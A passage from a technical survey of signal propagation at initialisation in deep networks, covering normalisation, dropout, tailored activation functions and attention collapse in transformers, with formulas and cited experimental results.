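and the mean squared gradient grows by the same factor. This factor is 1.6 for σ_w² = 1, 2.7 for σ_w² = 2 and 7.4 for σ_w² = 4, at any large depth. In a plain ReLU network with 100 layers, σ_w² = 4 would multiply the variance by 10³⁰. Scaling the branches thus replaces a precise condition on the weight variance with a loose one.

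The kernels also retain information about the inputs. At σ_w² = 2, all L branches together change correlations about as much as a single plain ReLU layer, so a correlation of 0.5 rises to only 0.59. The off-diagonal NTK entry is about 0.46 of the diagonal for a pair of inputs with initial correlation 0.5, and about 0.82 for a pair with initial correlation 0.9. With unscaled branches, both ratios would tend to ¼ with depth, as in a plain ReLU network.

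Values of s between 1/√L and 1/L also keep the initial signals stable. CompleteP chooses 1/L, but for what happens during training.

### Layer normalisation

Normalisation rescales the signals inside a network on every forward pass. Layer normalisation treats each input separately, subtracting the mean over a layer's neurons and dividing by their standard deviation. Jacot and colleagues showed that the effect of layer normalisation on a wide plain network depends on where it is placed.

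Normalisation before the activation function has no effect in their setting, because they scale inputs and activation functions so that pre-activations already have mean zero and variance 1. With other weight variances, it restores the size of the signal. A ReLU network without biases then has χ₁ = 1 for every σ_w, because rescaling a ReLU signal leaves the correlation map unchanged.

After the activation function, layer normalisation also removes the average activation, which every input shares and which makes inputs look alike. In a wide layer, this amounts to replacing φ by (φ − E[φ])/√Var φ. For a standard normal u, the Poincaré inequality states that

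Var φ(u) ≤ E[φ′(u)²],

with equality only if φ is linear. The normalised function therefore has a mean squared slope above 1, and the network is chaotic if the biases are small enough. For ReLU the ratio of the two sides is π/(π − 1) ≈ 1.47, so

χ₁ = [π/(π − 1)] × σ_w²/(σ_w² + σ_b²).

The ordered phase still exists when the bias variance exceeds 0.47 σ_w². But the usual small or zero biases put the network well into the chaotic phase, where the squared gradient doubles about every two layers.

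Jacot and colleagues tested their advice, to move networks towards chaos, on generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. In the ordered phase, the generator collapsed to a checkerboard pattern. After normalising the activation function and adjusting other settings to reach the chaotic phase, they obtained good images of faces without batch normalisation. They also changed the parameterisation and the learning rates of individual layers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the phase.

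### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation centres and scales each neuron's activations using their mean and standard deviation over a batch of training inputs. Jacot and colleagues showed that a single such layer after the last activation function controls the constant component of the NTK. Because each neuron's activations then sum to zero over the batch, only the output bias can shift all the outputs together. The quantity (1/m) Σ_ij Θ(x_i, x_j), which grows in proportion to m in the ordered phase, falls to σ_b².

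In every layer of a plain network, however, batch normalisation makes gradients explode. Consider a large batch in which all pairs of inputs are equally correlated. Subtracting the batch mean removes the part of each pre-activation that the inputs share, and dividing by the standard deviation turns the rest into nearly independent standard normal variables. The next layer multiplies their differences by σ_w, and the next normalisation divides σ_w out again. The squared gradient therefore grows by

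E[φ′(u)²]/Var φ(u)

per layer, which by the same inequality exceeds 1 for any nonlinear function. It is 1.47 for ReLU and 1.18 for tanh. Over 50 ReLU layers, the total growth is about 2 × 10⁸.

Batch normalisation removes biases when it subtracts the batch mean, so larger biases cannot restore criticality as they could with layer normalisation. Yang, Pennington and colleagues established the gradient explosion in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) and concluded that neither the weight variance nor the activation function can eliminate it. They could reduce it by keeping the network close to linear. For sine, multiplying the normalised pre-activations by γ changes the factor to γ²/tanh γ², which is 1.31 at γ² = 1 and 1.003 at γ² = 0.1.

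### Changing the activation function with depth

If being close to linear is what keeps deep layers stable, one can decide how close from the number of layers. Leaky ReLU offers the simplest example. With slope α for negative arguments, its correlation map is

M_α(c) = c + w (M(c) − c), with w = (1 − α)²/(1 + α²),

where M is the map for ordinary ReLU. One leaky layer has the effect of a fraction w of a ReLU layer. A residual layer at σ_w² = 2 and s = 1 has exactly this map with w = ½, so changing the activation function can slow the merging of inputs in the same way as a residual connection.

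Keeping wL fixed preserves correlations at any depth L. For example, if the network may raise a correlation of 0 to at most 0.9, which takes about 14 ordinary ReLU layers, then w has to be about 14/L. The slope α is then about 0.42 for 50 layers and 0.57 for 100.

In *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022) call leaky ReLUs chosen on this principle "tailored rectifiers". Their work builds on deep kernel shaping, which Martens and colleagues introduced in 2021. Deep kernel shaping shifts and rescales the input and output of a smooth activation function. The constants are chosen to keep the variance at 1, send uncorrelated inputs to uncorrelated outputs and limit the slope of the whole network's correlation map at c = 1 to a moderate value such as 1.5. In a 50-layer network, a total slope of 1.5 means a slope of about 1.008 per layer, so the network is slightly chaotic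 but too shallow for the chaos to matter.

Both papers report ImageNet results for networks without skip (residual) connections. With deep kernel shaping, these networks trained about as fast as standard residual networks if the optimiser was K-FAC, which uses an approximation to the curvature of the loss, but their test accuracy was slightly lower. Zhang and colleagues report accuracies competitive with those of residual networks of the same width and depth. Their networks did clearly better than networks with an edge-of-chaos initialisation, whose accuracy fell as layers were added.

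An edge-of-chaos initialisation sets χ₁ = 1 but leaves the second-order compression of inputs unchanged, while the tailored functions control the compression over the actual number of layers. The benefit of shaping therefore does not count against the theory of correlation maps, but suggests that χ₁ = 1 alone is too weak a target for a deep network. The reliance on a special optimiser also shows that a good initial kernel does not solve every training problem.

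### Why dropout destroys the critical point

Dropout is a method against overfitting. During training it sets randomly chosen activations to zero, keeps each of the others with probability ρ and divides those by ρ to preserve their average. If two inputs receive independent masks, the average product of their activations does not change, but the average square of each activation grows by a factor of 1/ρ. The variance recursion becomes

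q^(ℓ+1) = (σ_w²/ρ) E[φ(u)²] + σ_b²,

while the covariance recursion stays the same. Even two copies of the same input no longer have correlation 1 after the next layer. Their correlation is 1 − h, where

h = ((1 − ρ)/ρ) σ_w² E[φ(u)²]/q*.

Schoenholz and colleagues concluded that any amount of dropout destroys the critical point, because c = 1 is no longer a fixed point. Even at χ₁ = 1, correlations converge exponentially to some c* < 1 over a finite depth scale.

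*Dropout Universality* works out how this depth scale depends on h. For a smooth activation function at χ₁ = 1, dropout lowers the correlation by h per layer and compression raises it by βm², where m = 1 − c*. The two balance at m = √(h/β). The slope of the correlation map there is about 1 − 2βm, so

ξ ≈ 1/(2√(βh)).

For ReLU, compression is proportional to m^(3/2) instead, and the same calculation gives ξ proportional to h^(−1/3). The table shows exact depth scales, calculated from the recursions for the critical sine network with q* = 0.5 (before dropout) and for ReLU at (2, 0).

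| Dropout rate | Sine, depth scale in layers | ReLU, depth scale in layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49 | 14 |
| 1% | 16 | 6.2 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 2.3 |

A tenfold increase in the dropout rate divides the depth scale by about three for sine and by a little over two for ReLU, as the power laws predict. At ordinary dropout rates, the exact position on the phase diagram hardly matters, because dropout already limits correlations to a few layers.

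The square root also suggests how to distribute a given amount of dropout. In smooth networks, the total loss over all layers is proportional to the sum of √h, so applying 20 per cent dropout in half the layers gives a total loss about 30 per cent lower than applying 10 per cent in all of them. The propagation formula does not determine which half to choose. *Dropout Universality* favours the early layers on the separate argument that a mask near the input disturbs more of the layers above it.

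Experiments support placing dropout in early layers. In six-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, moving a block of three layers with 20 per cent dropout from the input end to the output end raised the final test loss from 1.82 to 3.62 and lowered accuracy from 43.1 to 39.5 per cent. This result is evidence for the argument about placement, not for the scaling laws. Compared with uniform dropout, early dropout reduced the final loss of fully connected CIFAR-10 networks by 18 to 35 per cent, but it reduced the lowest loss reached during training by only 1.4 to 2.5 per cent. Most of the benefit came from less overfitting late in training.

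### Why one dropout layer can improve the condition number

A single dropout layer just before the output has a different effect, because no later layers can repeat it. It raises the diagonal entries of the NTK and leaves the off-diagonal ones alone. In the ordered phase, where all entries otherwise approach p*, the small eigenvalues no longer vanish. They tend to (1/ρ − 1)(p* − σ_b²), and the condition number tends to

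κ = 1 + m p*/[(1/ρ − 1)(p* − σ_b²)].

For the ordered sine network with 50 layers and twelve training inputs, 20 per cent dropout reduces κ from 2.4 million to about 53, and 5 per cent dropout reduces it to about 250.

The two results are consistent because in both, dropout adds to the variance of each input but not to the covariances between inputs, which makes the inputs look more different from each other. Applied in every layer, dropout accumulates noise that erases the similarities between inputs, whereas applying it once, at the end, prevents a nearly constant kernel matrix from becoming singular.

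Better conditioning does not prevent poor generalisation, however. The test prediction in the twelve-input example is (r′ − r)/(p − r), and dropout increases only the denominator. The prediction falls from 0.78 to about 0.00002, as low as in the chaotic network of the same depth. The calculation gives each input one fixed mask, whereas ordinary dropout draws new masks at every step. The bound on κ therefore describes the response to a single step better than it describes a whole training run.

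### Two ways in which attention collapses

Transformers process a sequence of T tokens, which are words or parts of words, each represented by a vector. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of linearly transformed vectors from the whole sequence. It computes a score for each pair of tokens using two other linear maps, the queries and keys, then exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum to get the weights. Here c is the correlation between two tokens of the same sequence.

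Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, describe two problems caused by the size of the initial query and key weights. If these weights are too small, all attention scores are similar, so every token receives nearly the same average and the tokens become identical, which is called rank collapse. If they are too large, a few random tokens receive almost all the attention whatever the input, which makes training unstable. This is called entropy collapse because the attention weights have low entropy.

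The boundary between the two is sharp for very long sequences. Suppose the scores are Gaussian with standard deviation γ√(ln T), and the tokens are uncorrelated with variance 1. The largest of T such scores is typically about √2 γ ln T, while the average of e^score comes mainly from scores near γ² ln T. If γ is below √2, the sequence contains scores of that size, and many tokens share the weight. Above √2, such scores would exceed the largest one present, so the few top scores dominate the sum. At γ = 1.8, the weight is spread over the equivalent of about five tokens, however long the sequence. For tokens with correlation c, the threshold rises to √(2/(1 − c)). In sequences of realistic length, the change is gradual and begins at about half the threshold.

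Skip connections can prevent rank collapse but not entropy collapse. Below the threshold, attention adds a common vector to all tokens and leaves their differences alone. If a constant k multiplies the skip connection and σ_v² is the weight variance of the transformed vectors, each attention layer changes the correlation according to

c/(1 − c) → (1 + σ_v²/k²) × c/(1 − c).

With σ_v² = 0.2, a correlation of 0.1 grows over 60 attention layers to 0.9998 if k = 1, to 0.95 if k = 1.5 and to 0.68 if k = 2.

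### A trainability diagram for a 60-layer transformer

Giorlandino and Goldt combined this update with the known recursions for fully connected layers and layer normalisation. They then plotted the outcomes for a 60-layer BERT, a language model that learns to fill in masked words, against γ and k. Entropy collapse occurs when γ exceeds √2. Below √2, the network is trainable if k is above a minimum that rises with depth, and rank collapse occurs if k is below it.

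They trained models from all three regions on a collection of simple children's stories.

| Region | γ | k | Layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trainable | 0.02 | 1.5 and 2 | 60 | trained |
| rank collapse | 0.02 | 1 | 60 | failed |
| entropy collapse | 1.8 | 1, 1.5 and 2 | 12 | failed |

The models with entropy collapse were made shallower to rule out rank collapse as the cause of their failure. The value γ ≈ 0.02 corresponds to a standard software default, so ordinary transformers start far from entropy collapse, and only k needs checking as layers are added. The tests agree with the diagram, but they cover only a few settings, with one learning rate and a single pass through the data. For 60 layers, they show only that the minimum k is between 1 and 1.5.

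The theory also implies that the gradients of the query and key weights vanish below the threshold, so an ideal transformer at γ = 0.02 could not learn where to attend at first. According to Giorlandino and Goldt, the first training steps change the token vectors through the skip connections, which breaks the symmetry that the result depends on.

They also tried subtracting the average over the sequence from the attention output, which removes the common vector that causes rank collapse. In preliminary experiments, 30-layer models with this change trained in cases where standard attention failed. The fully connected layers then limit the depth again, and they would have to be at the edge of chaos for the depth to be unlimited.

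Larger language models show the same two failures before training. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the weights inside the transformer blocks of trained models with random ones and followed the token vectors of 96 long documents from layer to layer. Across 156 such runs, small initial weights mostly led to collapse, in which a document's token vectors varied in few directions, while large weights mostly led to noise, in which documents became hard to tell apart. In eight trained models from five families, the vectors settled in a common region between these extremes.

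These trained models had 28 to 48 blocks. In a separate analysis, Song and colleagues found that another language model, Pythia-1.4B, drifted away from this region at first but came to stay in it during training. A tendency to drift at initialisation therefore does not prevent such a model from training.

### Gradients with and without layer normalisation

Most current transformers use pre-layer normalisation (pre-LN), which applies layer normalisation at the start of each branch. Some recent designs replace the normalisation with a function such as tanh(az) or erf(az), applied to each coordinate separately. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, calculated how this replacement affects the initial gradients.

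With pre-LN, every branch receives an input of the same size, so each block adds about the same amount to the variance of the running signal. After b blocks, the variance is proportional to b. Normalisation divides the signal by its standard deviation, which divides the squared gradient through the branch by the variance. Block b therefore multiplies the squared gradient by about 1 + ζ/b, and the product over B blocks grows as B^ζ. The exponent is

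ζ = ½σ_m²/(½σ_m² + σ_a²),

where σ_m² and σ_a² are the products of the two weight variances in the fully connected and attention branches. It never exceeds 1, whatever the weight variances.

With a tanh-like function, the variance also grows in proportion to b, but the function saturates. The share of neurons that still pass gradients falls only as 1/√b, as in the tanh residual networks of Yang and Schoenholz. The product then grows as e^(constant × √B), and larger weights can make the constant arbitrarily large. Alekseev calls this regime subcritical.

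The table shows how much the mean squared gradient grows from the last block to the first in a standard vision transformer with the default initialisation. It gives only the leading terms and omits slowly varying prefactors.

| Blocks | Pre-LN (ζ ≈ 0.67) | erf(z) instead of normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 6 |
| 128 | 25 | 280 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 7 million |

The derivation assumes that attention is uniform and that every pair of tokens is equally similar. Real images violate the second assumption, but in a 128-block vision transformer the measured gradient growth in the middle and deep blocks was typically within a factor of 1.25 of the prediction.

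A pre-LN transformer therefore has no critical weight variance to tune to, because the squared gradient grows at most linearly with depth whatever the variance. Without normalisation, the weight scale, the constant a and the learning rate all matter, increasingly so as the network gets deeper. A smaller a reduces the growth, but the deeper the network, the smaller a must be to match pre-LN.

Alekseev found these trends in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The erf networks learned more slowly as depth increased and failed beyond a certain depth, which was greater for smaller a. The pre-LN networks learned at about the same rate at every depth tested, and a 12-block pre-LN network remained stable with initial weights up to four times as large. Lower learning rates and longer warm-up helped the erf networks with large a. Networks converged much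 more slowly when a started too small, at 0.1.

Each setting was run once, usually for 10 to 20 passes through the data, so the experiments can show where training fails early but not which design eventually reaches the highest accuracy.
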